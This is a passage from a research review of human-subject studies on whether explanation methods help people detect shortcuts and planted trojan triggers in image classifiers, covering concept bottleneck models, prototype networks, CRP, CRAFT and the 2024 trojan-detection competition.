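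|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| General | People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong relation | People walking, but not always on the tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Müller's participants rated general concepts lower than precise ones, and no better than concepts that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected general concepts to do as well as precise ones, because being on the tracks is dangerous whatever the person is doing there. Participants who commented on precision usually wanted more and never complained of too much. Participants in the Two4Two study similarly expected every image to fit a rule.

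A preference for concept images that closely match the original makes shortcuts harder to catch. An AI that relies on the background will produce concept images that look more like the original than those of an AI that ignores the background, and people with this preference will tend to see the resemblance as a strength.

The low rating for irrelevant concepts seems to contradict this, since participants marked the AI down when the images had only clothing or an accessory in common. But those images also showed no relation to the tracks, and participants usually mentioned that the tracks were missing. They may have objected to the AI leaving out the tracks rather than to its use of clothing or accessories.

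Participants also wrote a short label for what the AI had detected in each set of images. For the irrelevant concepts, only 42% of the labels mentioned a surface feature such as clothing, although such a feature was the only thing the images systematically shared. Some people just wrote "person" or "man". The labels had to be brief, so leaving out the jeans doesn't prove that someone missed them. Still, many participants apparently rejected the explanation without identifying the irrelevant feature, unlike the data scientist, who had identified the spike at 38 and accepted it.

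### What were participants judging?

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants replaced a hard question with an easier one, which psychologists call substitution. Participants may have asked whether each feature mattered to the danger instead of what the AI had represented, and they ignored the background because it did not matter to the danger.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) gives the idea some support. An instruction video told participants that the AI could detect people but not assess risk. They still rated it lower when it missed people in danger, and people's position relative to the tracks affected ratings more than any other factor in the study. This is somewhat reasonable, because missing someone on the tracks has worse consequences than missing someone on a platform. But it shows that participants were judging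 more than the task the AI had been given.

A related theory explains how people interpret attribution maps. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people expect an AI to decide as they would, and compare its map with the one they would draw themselves. In simplified form, a person's belief that the AI chose class *c* for image *x*, after seeing map *e*, is

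$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\, \exp\!\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e_c))\big]$$

Here *P*(*c* | *x*) is the person's belief before seeing the map, *e*_c is the map the person would draw for class *c*, and "sim" is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between that map and the one shown. The constant λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts against a class. In a test with 89 images, the theory's predictions correlated strongly with participants' answers (0.86, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking).

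The formula shows how someone could learn nothing from a map that marks a shortcut. Suppose a viewer is 80% sure that the AI will call a hand X-ray "pre-puberty" and gives the next age group 20%. The map marks only a hospital tag, which the viewer would not have marked for either class. Both similarities are 0, so both beliefs shrink by the same factor, and the viewer is still 80% sure. The theory concerns which class people expect, not whether they find fault with the model.

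### Ratings are not answers about shortcuts

Unlike planted-shortcut tests, the railway experiments used no classifier. The researchers chose the AI's decisions and the concept images by hand. This let them vary each feature independently, which a real explanation method would not allow, but it also meant that the AI's reliance on the background was part of the scenario, so no one could check it.

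Müller and Klausing also did not ask participants to name a shortcut, say which features repeated or judge whether the AI should use them. A participant who spotted the repeated background and disapproved of the AI using it could show this only by moving the slider.

Other considerations affected the slider far more. In Müller's earlier experiment, participants' ratings of the AI with precise concepts averaged about 89 when they agreed with its decision and 37 when they disagreed. Someone who noticed the background might therefore have seen it as a minor weakness in an AI that had made the right decision. The 2026 experiment did not collect written reasons, so its ratings are as ambiguous as those Adebayo's group reported. Substitution is a plausible explanation of the ratings, but the experiment did not test it.

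The participants were also novices. Railway safety experts or AI developers might have been more suspicious, but technical experience may not be enough, since the data scientists who accepted the spike at age 38 had it too.

### Watermarks, cacti and direct questions

Müller and Klausing contrast their result with earlier studies in which concept explanations helped people detect biases, including a test of the concept relevance propagation method. Those studies typically involved a single feature that is easy to isolate, such as a watermark on a medical image. An explanation can show a small patch with little besides the watermark, so people can easily see what the model used and conclude that it shouldn't have. In a railway scene, the background surrounds the person, so viewers have to compare several whole pictures and keep track of the other features too.

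This is a sensible distinction, although the list of successes includes the 2022 study by Adebayo's group, in which only warned participants with TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Real scenes could also be harder than the ones in the experiment. If the concept images all showed rural areas or sunny weather but never the same place twice, people would have trouble noticing the similarity.

Naming the feature seems to help people recognize a shortcut as a fault. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues asked 18 machine-learning practitioners to examine a bird classifier. The researchers had chosen its training images so that a cactus appeared with every Gila woodpecker and with no other bird, and they planted a similar link between water and hooded mergansers. The practitioners could see a list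 of named concepts for each species, among other explanations. Five used such lists to question the model's features, and quickly spotted "cactus" and "water" as potential problems.

But the practitioners did not think to look for faults behind correct predictions unless the researchers prompted them. Some assumed that anything a map highlighted in a correctly classified image must be a relevant feature. This assumption would make it easier to miss a shortcut that produces correct predictions.

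Researchers can ask people what a feature shows, so that people don't have to judge whether it is a fault. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), workers on Mechanical Turk looked at five images that strongly activated one of a network's internal features, with heat maps marking the important pixels. They said whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each feature, and if most of them chose a separate object or the background, the researchers classed it as spurious. They classed 160 of 1,160 features as spurious.

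The workers only had to say what the heat maps marked, because the researchers had decided in advance what would count as a fault. Nobody had planted these features, so there were no known answers against which to check the workers' judgements. Their rule is also too crude for some tasks, since a railway AI should take account of the tracks even though they are separate from the person. It may not work for traits such as race or gender either, because a heat map cannot locate them in one part of an image.

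## Can people find and remove shortcuts in models built to be interpretable?

People can remove shortcuts from a model built to be interpretable if they get a list of the features it uses and know that some of them are suspect. In one study, each of the 30 participants improved the model on average, taking about half a minute per task. But the list made the task much easier, and none of the studies tested whether people would discover a shortcut missing from the list.

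### Named concepts and learned patches

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for a fixed set of named concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "water", and then calculates the label from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) described the original design, in which the network learns to match concept labels that people have given to the training images. This takes a lot of labelling, and the labels leave out any shortcut that people haven't thought of.

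Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid most of this work by converting a finished network. They represent each concept *i* as a direction *c*ᵢ inside the network, which they find from example pictures, as TCAV does, or from a text description. With *f*(*x*) for the network's internal representation of image *x*, the concept score and the score for class *k* are

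$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{score}_k(x) = \sum_i w_{ki}\, s_i(x) + b_k$$

The weights *w* are the explanation. This model uses only concept scores to make predictions, so a large weight on "dog" affects them. TCAV, by contrast, tests a concept on a model that doesn't require it.

The restriction can lower accuracy. On a task with 100 kinds of object, the original network got 70.1% right and the converted one 52.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore built a hybrid, which adds a second predictor with access to all of *f*(*x*). The hybrid got 68.0% right, but some of its reasoning no longer uses named concepts.

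Prototype networks use pictures in place of names. During training, the network learns a set of prototypes, each of which stands for a small image patch. To classify a new image, it compares every prototype **p**ⱼ with every position (*a*, *b*) in the image and keeps the best match:

$$g_j(x) = \max_{a,b}\ \text{sim}\big(\mathbf{p}_j,\, f(x)_{a,b}\big)$$

A weighted sum of these matches gives the class scores. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) compare their version, *PIP-Net*, to a scoring sheet where each patch found in the image adds evidence for a class. A user inspects a prototype by looking at the training patches that match it best. If the patches all show branches and no bird, the network is probably using the background.

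Both designs let a user edit the model by setting a weight to zero. For example, a hypothetical model that separates waterbirds from landbirds might give webbed feet a weight of 2, water 3 and forest −3, with a positive score meaning "waterbird".

| Picture | Concepts present | Score before | Score without water and forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck in a forest | Webbed feet, forest | 2 − 3 = −1 (landbird) | 2 (waterbird) |
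| Gull at sea, feet hidden | Water | 3 (waterbird) | 0 (undecided) |

The edit corrects the model's classification of this duck and will do the same for every other duck in a forest. But it also removes the only evidence the model had for identifying the gull. The model never learned to use the gull's beak because the water was enough to classify it.

### Choosing from ten concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues planted shortcuts by choosing training photographs rather than altering them. In one of their nine tasks, every training picture of a keyboard also had a cat, while the test pictures of keyboards had no cats. Each task had five classes, and only one class had a shortcut.

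The researchers recruited 30 volunteers, aiming for machine-learning practitioners and researchers. For each task, participants saw the five class names and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They chose which concepts to delete and learned their edited models' accuracy only after finishing all nine tasks. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

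The researchers compared these edits with three alternatives. Random pruning deleted the same number of concepts from the same ten. Greedy pruning repeatedly deleted the concept whose removal raised accuracy most, which required access to the new kind of images. Fine-tuning trained the model further on those images. The table shows average accuracy on the affected class.

| Model | Unedited | Random pruning | Participants | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuning |
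|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

Participants chose their deletions well, since random deletions made the models slightly worse and theirs did nearly as well as the greedy search. Eight of the 30 participants improved the model in every task, and 26 did so in at least six tasks. Participants achieved about half the gain of fine-tuning, although Furby and colleagues, summarising this study, write that they did only slightly worse than fine-tuning.

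Accuracy is an indirect measure of whether participants found the shortcut. Participants who delete an average of 3.65 of ten concepts at random will remove any particular one 36.5% of the time. Deleting the right concept may also improve accuracy only slightly. In a separate experiment without participants, Yuksekgonul and colleagues deleted the concept known to be the shortcut, for example "dog" from a model trained on tables with dogs. Accuracy rose only from 65.6% to 68.6%. It reached 75.0% when they also scaled up the remaining weights, because deleting a large weight puts a class at a disadvantage against the other four.

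### Judging patches

Prototype networks have a practical advantage for finding shortcuts because their candidates come from the training images, so nobody has to name possible shortcuts in advance. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, tested people on shortcuts that occur naturally in bird photographs. The researchers pasted birds onto the backgrounds of other species to find the five species for which a network depended most on the background, and concentrated on those.

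Ten laypeople judged whether each highlighted patch covered part of the bird or almost only background. If at least 80% chose "background", the researchers penalised the network for using that patch and trained it further. They then repeated the procedure with ten new people. Participants took six seconds per image on average and agreed with each other 96% of the time.

In the first round, participants identified 19 of 97 patches as background. After the correction, the network mostly stopped using those backgrounds, but for one species it started relying on a new one, the sea. The second group identified this too, and by the third round every prototype was acceptable. The average F1 score on the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.69, where 1 means no missed birds or false identifications.

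Like the *Salient ImageNet* workers, the participants only said what a highlight covered and did not have to diagnose anything. The procedure would miss a shortcut on the bird itself, such as a coloured leg ring, because everyone would correctly answer "bird".

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, planted a more conspicuous feature by adding a coloured square to every training image of 100 bird species. They gave each species a different colour and left the images of another 100 species unchanged. They told 31 people from Prolific to remove every prototype that focused entirely on one of the squares, as quickly as possible.

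Participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, with a standard deviation of 44.6, even though they all edited the same model and knew exactly what to look for. Many of them must therefore have missed prototypes that focused on squares, removed others that didn't, or both.

Despite these mistakes, accuracy on validation images fell by only 0.5 points, because the software looks for a new set of weights that performs about as well without the deleted prototypes. The study was mainly a test of that software, which needed about 2 minutes of computation per participant, compared with 94 for Bontempelli and colleagues' method, so it is better evidence of how quickly people can edit a model than of how accurately they can find its flaws.

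### Removal followed by retraining

For *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Eric Enouen and Sainyam Galhotra asked six computer science graduate students to edit PIP-Nets and post-hoc concept bottleneck models. Each student examined both types on two datasets and marked every concept that seemed spurious.

The first dataset, Waterbirds, is artificial. About 95% of its training images show waterbirds in front of water or landbirds in front of land, and the rest have the backgrounds reversed. The second, MetaShift, contains ordinary photographs of cats and dogs in which the animal is linked to an indoor or outdoor setting.

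For PIP-Net, the students saw the ten patches that best matched each prototype and could also open three full images. For the other model, they saw a list of words. The researchers had put likely shortcuts such as "beach", "forest" and "bookcase" into the concept bank, the collection of concepts available to the model, and told the students in general terms that they had done so.

Two students examined each trained copy of a model. With PIP-Net, the pairs agreed on 97.9% of Waterbirds concepts and 82.4% of MetaShift concepts. With word lists, they agreed on only 51.4% and 44.8%, so at least one student in each pair was wrong about roughly half the concepts on average. These figures don't show how many shortcuts the students found, because they compare the students' answers with each other and not with the known truth.

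Enouen and Galhotra judged the edits by worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the combination of class and background it gets wrong most often, such as waterbirds on land. They measured it after removing the marked concepts, after ordinary retraining, and after retraining with their own method, CBDebug.

| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Removed, then CBDebug |
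|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc model, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc model, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and hurt the post-hoc model badly. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 concepts and the post-hoc model only 10 to 30. Like the invented bird model, a model with few concepts may have little left to rely on once the shortcuts are gone.

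CBDebug uses the students' choices to change the training data. It scores every training image for the removed concepts and then trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairs of concept scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If η is the classifier's estimate of the probability that image *i* came from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i, v_i)}$$

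where *y*ᵢ is its label and *v*ᵢ its scores for the removed concepts. Images that contradict the shortcut look more like shuffled ones and so count for more. In one student's session, the 56 waterbirds on land had an average weight of 7.1, compared with 0.6 for the 1,057 waterbirds on water. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the removed concepts into images that fit the shortcut.

It is hard to tell how much the students contributed to the improvement, partly because the study did not test CBDebug with randomly chosen concepts. For PIP-Net, an existing method that needs no human feedback reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, so involving people improved results by 4 points on one dataset and about 1 on the other. Results also varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the post-hoc model on Waterbirds.

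### What the list gives away

Everyone in these studies was a warned participant, as this report uses the term. Enouen and Galhotra's instructions explained shortcuts with the example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked participants to remove concepts that could prevent the model from working in the real world and suggested looking for ones unrelated to the class, but did not say which feature was the problem.

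With that advice, a participant who sees "keyboard" above a list of ten words can do well without learning anything about the model, just by knowing that animals are not part of keyboards. Enouen and Galhotra showed how effective this kind of knowledge can be by giving the same job to GPT-3.5, a language model that saw only the task and the concept names. When retrained with GPT-3.5's choices, the post-hoc model had a worst-group accuracy of 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, close to the results with the students.

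The pruning study supports the claim that people can recognise an implausible concept once they see it in a list. This is narrower than Furby and colleagues' conclusion that concept explanations help people understand a model's bias. Such a list is useful because the model's weights determine which ten concepts appear, so an engineer with no idea what is wrong would get a few concepts to investigate. But as with the eight candidate triggers in Casper and colleagues' test, picking "cat" from a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

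A group without the list would have shown how much the list helped. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) criticises a similar gap in studies of concept models as decision aids, because some of those studies had no group working without AI support. No participants in the pruning studies had to find the shortcut from predictions or an example grid.

The instructions also removed a difficulty that had mattered in earlier experiments, where participants judging dog-breed models or railway scenes had to decide for themselves whether an odd feature was a fault. Here the researchers told participants that irrelevant features were faults and asked them to delete those features rather than judge the whole model.

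### Shortcuts that are missing from the list

The results for individual tasks suggest what happens when the concept bank does not include the shortcut. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built each task's bank by looking up the task's five class names in ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, and collecting the classes' parts and properties. They did not look up the shortcut. The table shows the hybrid model's accuracy on the affected class.

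| Affected class (shortcut) | Other classes | Unedited | Participants | Greedy pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard (cat) | Beach, bus, airplane, bird | 52.0% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Bed (dog) | Airplane, car, cow, keyboard | 72.0% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Bed (cat) | Beach, car, airplane, bird | 70.0% | 78.9% | 81.3% |
| Couch (cat) | Beach, motorcycle, airplane, bird | 70.0% | 76.3% | 88.3% |
| Car (snow) | Dog, airplane, couch, bird | 64.0% | 80.7% | 81.7% |
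| Fork (tomato) | Car, table, bed, computer | 58.0% | 65.5% | 70.7% |
| Television (fireplace) | Bus, cat, computer, snowboard | 48.0% | 53.5% | 56.4% |
| Pillow (clock) | Bus, cat, computer, snowboard | 80.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Painting (lamp) | Bus, cat, computer, snowboard | 64.0% | 64.0% | 65.9% |

In all four tasks where the shortcut was a cat or dog, another class was also an animal. The bank therefore probably contained animal concepts that participants could delete in place of the shortcut. None of the classes would have supplied a word for a lamp or a fireplace, and even the greedy search achieved little in those tasks. The snow task doesn't fit this pattern, and with only 50 test images per class, the smaller differences are unreliable. Still, the most likely reason for the poor results with lamps is that the list held nothing worth deleting, so better judgement by the participants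 would not have helped.

A shortcut without a name can still affect the prediction through other concepts. Suppose that adding water to a picture moves its internal representation by a distance *t* along the "water" direction. If all directions have length 1, and θ is the angle between "water" and another concept *j*, the score for *j* changes by

$$\Delta s_j = t\cos\theta$$

The class score then changes by *w*ⱼ*t* cos θ, even if "water" has no weight or was never in the bank. With *t* = 1, cos θ = 0.5 and a weight of 2 on "duck-like body", the waterbird score rises by 1. Both the concept and its weight look sensible, so the user has no reason to delete the concept.

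A shortcut can also affect the hybrid model through its second predictor, which uses the whole internal representation without dividing it into named concepts. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues deleted the concept known to be the shortcut and rescaled the weights, accuracy rose by 9.3 points in the plain model and 5.8 in the hybrid. But the participants' edits helped both models about equally.

Retraining can also bring a deleted shortcut back through a different concept. The original Waterbirds model in Enouen and Galhotra's study relied on "beach", "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds, and on "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. After these concepts were removed and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, "water" and "bamboo" appeared among its top concepts. In the cat-and-dog model, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". A user who edits the concept list only once would miss these replacements,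 which is why Bontempelli and colleagues kept showing people new patches until they found no more background.

Prototype networks avoid the problem of missing names, but all of a class's prototypes can learn the shortcut. Bontempelli and colleagues trained one of these networks on bird images with planted coloured squares, allowing two prototypes per species, and for one species both learned the square. Deleting them would have left the network with no prototypes for recognising that species. When the researchers pushed the two prototypes to differ, one still learned the square and the other learned nothing useful.

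Software that protects accuracy may even prevent a user from removing a shortcut. Donnelly and colleagues' program blocks the deletion of a prototype if no set of weights can fit the training data nearly as well without it. In a skin-cancer model, it blocked the deletion of a prototype that seemed to focus on the wrong thing. When the researchers removed the prototype anyway, test accuracy fell from 70.4% to 57.9%. They present the block as a useful warning, and it may have been, but a strong shortcut would trigger the same warning, and removing it would cause the same drop if the test images also contained it.

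## When have explanations helped people find a planted feature?

Explanations have helped most when the planted feature occupied a distinct part of the image and people had something to compare it with, such as a list of possible answers or wrong predictions caused by the shortcut. In the two best results, people were right 81% of the time about whether a model used a black border, and 94% of the time about the output of a model that relied on snow. Both groups saw discovered concepts, the type of explanation that did badly in the Two4Two study.

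### A black border

Müller and Klausing contrast their railway results with successes such as a test of concept relevance propagation (CRP), which splits an attribution map into one map per concept. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues prepared two networks that recognise everyday objects. For the first, they put a thick black border around the training images of 30 randomly chosen classes, so the border helped predict those classes. For the second, they put the border around every training image, which made it useless for predicting the class.

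Every test image also had the border, so participants could not answer just by seeing it. Only the border's effect on the model differed. When the researchers cropped it out, the first network's score for the class fell by 31% on average, while the second network's fell by 0.3%.

CRP builds on an older attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and divides it among the network's units, working backwards layer by layer. If *R*ⱼ is the relevance that has reached unit *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the amount that unit *i* contributed to it, then unit *i* receives

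$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For example, if a unit with a relevance of 8 got 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs receive relevances of 6 and 2. CRP does the same, but at one layer it keeps only the relevance of a single channel, a group of units that respond to the same pattern across the image. The heat map then shows where that pattern mattered. CRP also provides example images in which the channel contributed most to the prediction, to show what the pattern is.

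The researchers recruited 125 workers on Mechanical Turk and gave each of five groups one type of explanation. Each worker saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and answered yes or no when asked whether the border affected the prediction. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Perceived clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
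| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

CRP beat Grad-CAM by about 17 points, a gap too large to attribute to chance even with 25 people per group. People with CRP recognised the border's influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 75% and 53%, so participants wrongly saw an influence in almost half of the explanations from the unaffected network. Achtibat and colleagues noticed that some heat maps put disproportionate relevance on the border even when the network ignored it.

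Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. The group with Integrated Gradients was the most confident but did no better than guessing, much like the workers in the caption experiment. CRP got the lowest rating for clarity, although it was the most useful.

The CRP group had the advantage of concept labels, which no other group saw. Its display showed the four most relevant concepts, each with a suggested label that a program wrote and the researchers refined where they thought it necessary. If a label mentioned a dark frame, a participant could have answered from the label alone. No group saw the CRP display without labels, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the method.

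Participants also knew about the border from the start, so the test measured whether they could confirm a suspicion. The researchers had confirmed it much more clearly by cropping the border. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that participants' prior knowledge may have affected the outcome and that future work should test this separately.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Participants in the husky-and-wolf experiment had to work out more for themselves. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the task with a classifier trained on photographs in which the background indicated which animal was shown. They asked people whether they trusted the classifier, both before and after showing them explanations. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the task to measure understanding instead of trust. *Sparks of Explainability*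 reports the same experiment, which had 1,150 participants, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence. The husky-and-wolf part had 242 participants.

The classifier relied on whether the background was snow or grass. Participants studied five training photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new photographs. They did this three times, with new training photographs each time, and could look back at the earlier ones. Most groups also saw an attribution map with each training photograph, but nobody saw maps during the tests, so participants could not get the answers from them.

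Half of the photographs were ones the classifier got wrong, so someone who answered according to the animal would be right only half the time. To do well, participants had to learn what the classifier did, including its mistakes.

This is one of the better-controlled studies because it had two comparison groups. One group saw photographs and predictions without a map. The other saw maps that highlighted whatever stood out in the photograph, regardless of the classifier, to control for the possibility that people pay more attention when shown any map.

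| Map shown during training | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average relative to no map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1.00 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| Gradient × input | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 1.20 |
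| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

The last column shows what Colin and colleagues call utility. Grad-CAM users averaged 82.5% over the three tests and people without maps averaged 61.6%, so Grad-CAM's utility is 82.5/61.6 = 1.34. Grad-CAM, Occlusion (which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes) and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. The unrelated maps were slightly worse than no map, so extra attention does not explain the gains.

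A simple model shows how large the effect was. Suppose that participants follow the background rule on a share *q* of the photographs and that the classifier always follows it too. On the rest, participants are right half the time. Their accuracy is then

$$q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+q)$$

An accuracy of 61.6% corresponds to *q* = 0.23, and 82.5% to *q* = 0.65. On these assumptions, Grad-CAM nearly tripled how often people applied the rule. Participants did not have to state the rule, so the experiment can't show how many could have named the snow.

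This is the strongest evidence for attribution maps, but it seems to conflict with the dog-breed studies, where people with SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model middling ratings. The differences between the tasks probably matter. The dog-breed testers saw images on which the shortcut still worked, so the model looked competent, while the husky-and-wolf participants saw the classifier misclassify a husky as a wolf, with the map marking the snow. They also had to predict an output, not judge whether relying on snow was acceptable.

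The group without maps also saw the wrong predictions and still did poorly, so those predictions weren't enough on their own. Like people who study an example grid, this group saw ordinary photographs with the model's outputs. But it had seen only 15 photographs by the end, compared with 50 in the Two4Two grid, and they weren't sorted by score. A full grid with all the snowy pictures on one side might have revealed the rule without maps.

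### Adding concepts to the maps

Fel also led the development of CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), a concept discovery method that produced an even better result on the same task. The method cuts images into crops, records the network's activations for each crop and splits these activations into concepts with a non-negative factorisation. The researchers started with all the images that the model assigned to a class, including those it got wrong, because they thought using only correct predictions could hide biases.

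CRAFT then ranks the concepts by their effect on the output. It turns each concept up and down at random, and measures how much the output *Y* still varies when every concept except concept *i* stays fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all concepts except } i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

If the output were 3 × snow + 1 × ears, and both concepts varied independently over the same range, snow would account for 9/10 of the variance and ears for 1/10, so a user would see crops of snow at the top of the list. The Two4Two display did not rank its components this way, and they were only weakly connected to the model's score.

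People who trained with CRAFT predicted the classifier's output correctly 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the time in the three tests, for a utility of 1.53. By the simple model above, they followed the background rule about 89% of the time, so nearly everyone seems to have worked out what the classifier was doing.

Much of CRAFT's lead over Grad-CAM came from combining concepts with heat maps that showed where each concept occurred in the image. Utility was 1.38 for a separate group that saw only the concepts, barely above Grad-CAM's 1.34. ACE, the older discovery method that had trouble isolating the hospital tag, reached 1.15. CRP also pairs each concept with a map of the image being explained, so both of the best results for discovered concepts come from displays that show what the model responded to and where.

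The figures for the groups without concepts are identical to those in the earlier experiment, so Fel and colleagues evidently reused them and recruited only the concept groups. The groups may therefore have differed in more than the explanation, though only a very unusual set of participants would account for a rise from 62% to 94%.

CRAFT didn't help with every kind of error. In another part of the benchmark, participants predicted when a standard network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes, a mistake nobody had planted. No attribution map helped significantly more than seeing only the photographs and predictions. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed because they show only which parts of an image affect the prediction, which is enough to tell snow from grass but not one kind of ear from another. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two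 classes looked alike.

People who used CRAFT on the foxes did worse than people without explanations, with a utility of 0.87, even though CRAFT should have supplied the missing information about what the model sees. The explanation about location is therefore incomplete at best. Perhaps the concepts were hard to tell apart, or perhaps, without a planted shortcut to guarantee a simple rule, the network had none for participants to learn.

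### Twelve trojans and eight answers

The trojan benchmark by Casper and colleagues used methods that synthesise images from scratch, so they don't need a picture of the planted feature. A user names a class, such as "cicada", and the method searches for a picture that makes the network predict it. If the network has learned to associate forks with cicadas, something like a fork may appear. The researchers also tried 16 attribution methods, which need a picture containing the feature, and most struggled to beat an edge detector even with such pictures.

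The researchers planted 12 triggers of three types in one network.

| Type of trigger | Triggers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object already in the image | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

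The study tested nine synthesis methods, two of them new. Each method supplied ten images for each trigger, and participants chose the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people judged the images from each method, and a tenth group of 100 saw the images from all nine, for a total of 1,000 participants.

With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. That is a clear success for people who knew nothing about the network, but they still missed the trigger about half the time, even though the right answer was among the options. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, then (0.49 − 0.125)/0.875, or about 42%, recognised it.

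Success also varied sharply by type of trigger, which the average doesn't show. No method was generally successful with styles. If people using the best method only guessed on the four style questions, they must have been right about 67% of the time on the other eight.

The style triggers were hard for people to find even though the network had learned them well. They worked at least 82% of the time, while the fork worked only 31% of the time. A style has no outline or fixed place, so an image made to imitate it may contain a patchy texture that people cannot match to any of the options.

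The most successful methods used an image generator, a network that draws realistic pictures. They adjusted the generator until its pictures, pasted into other images, made the classifier predict the chosen class. One of the new methods then replaced the synthetic picture with natural images that drew a similar response from the classifier. Methods that visualised single units inside the classifier did worse than those that started from the class output. Casper and colleagues suggest that this is because a trigger usually affects a combination of units, many of which also respond to unrelated things.

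People who saw the images from all nine methods did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. Different methods worked for different triggers, and it was hard to predict which method would work for which trigger. This is a problem for someone looking for an unknown trigger, because nine methods may suggest nine different objects.

The researchers also gave the questions to CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. CLIP compared the synthetic images with each of the eight options and divided its confidence among the options. People did better and were more consistent. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers counted people's correct answers but averaged CLIP's confidence in the correct option. CLIP also dates from 2021 and only measures similarity, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model that can reason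 about images would do.

### The 2024 competition

In September 2023, the researchers opened the benchmark to outsiders and offered $4,000 to whoever beat the 49% record. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants had to supply ten images or captions for each of the 12 triggers, and the organisers showed each entry to 100 new workers. The rules excluded entries that relied entirely on other people's code.

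Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that an entry by Yun's team set a new record. The team improved one of the generator methods from the original benchmark. They penalised pictures that resembled the target class, since a picture of a cicada reveals nothing unusual about a network that labels it "cicada". They also compared the network with a clean one to find classes that only the network with the trojan confused with the target.

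The remaining entries finished in this order:

- Moore and colleagues synthesised a trigger, had CLIP describe it in words and used an image generator to redraw it from the description.
- Nicolson supplied only words, using a concept method called TextCAVs.
- Tagade and Rumbelow synthesised varied images of each target class. They found that the ordinary features of the class tended to crowd out the trigger.

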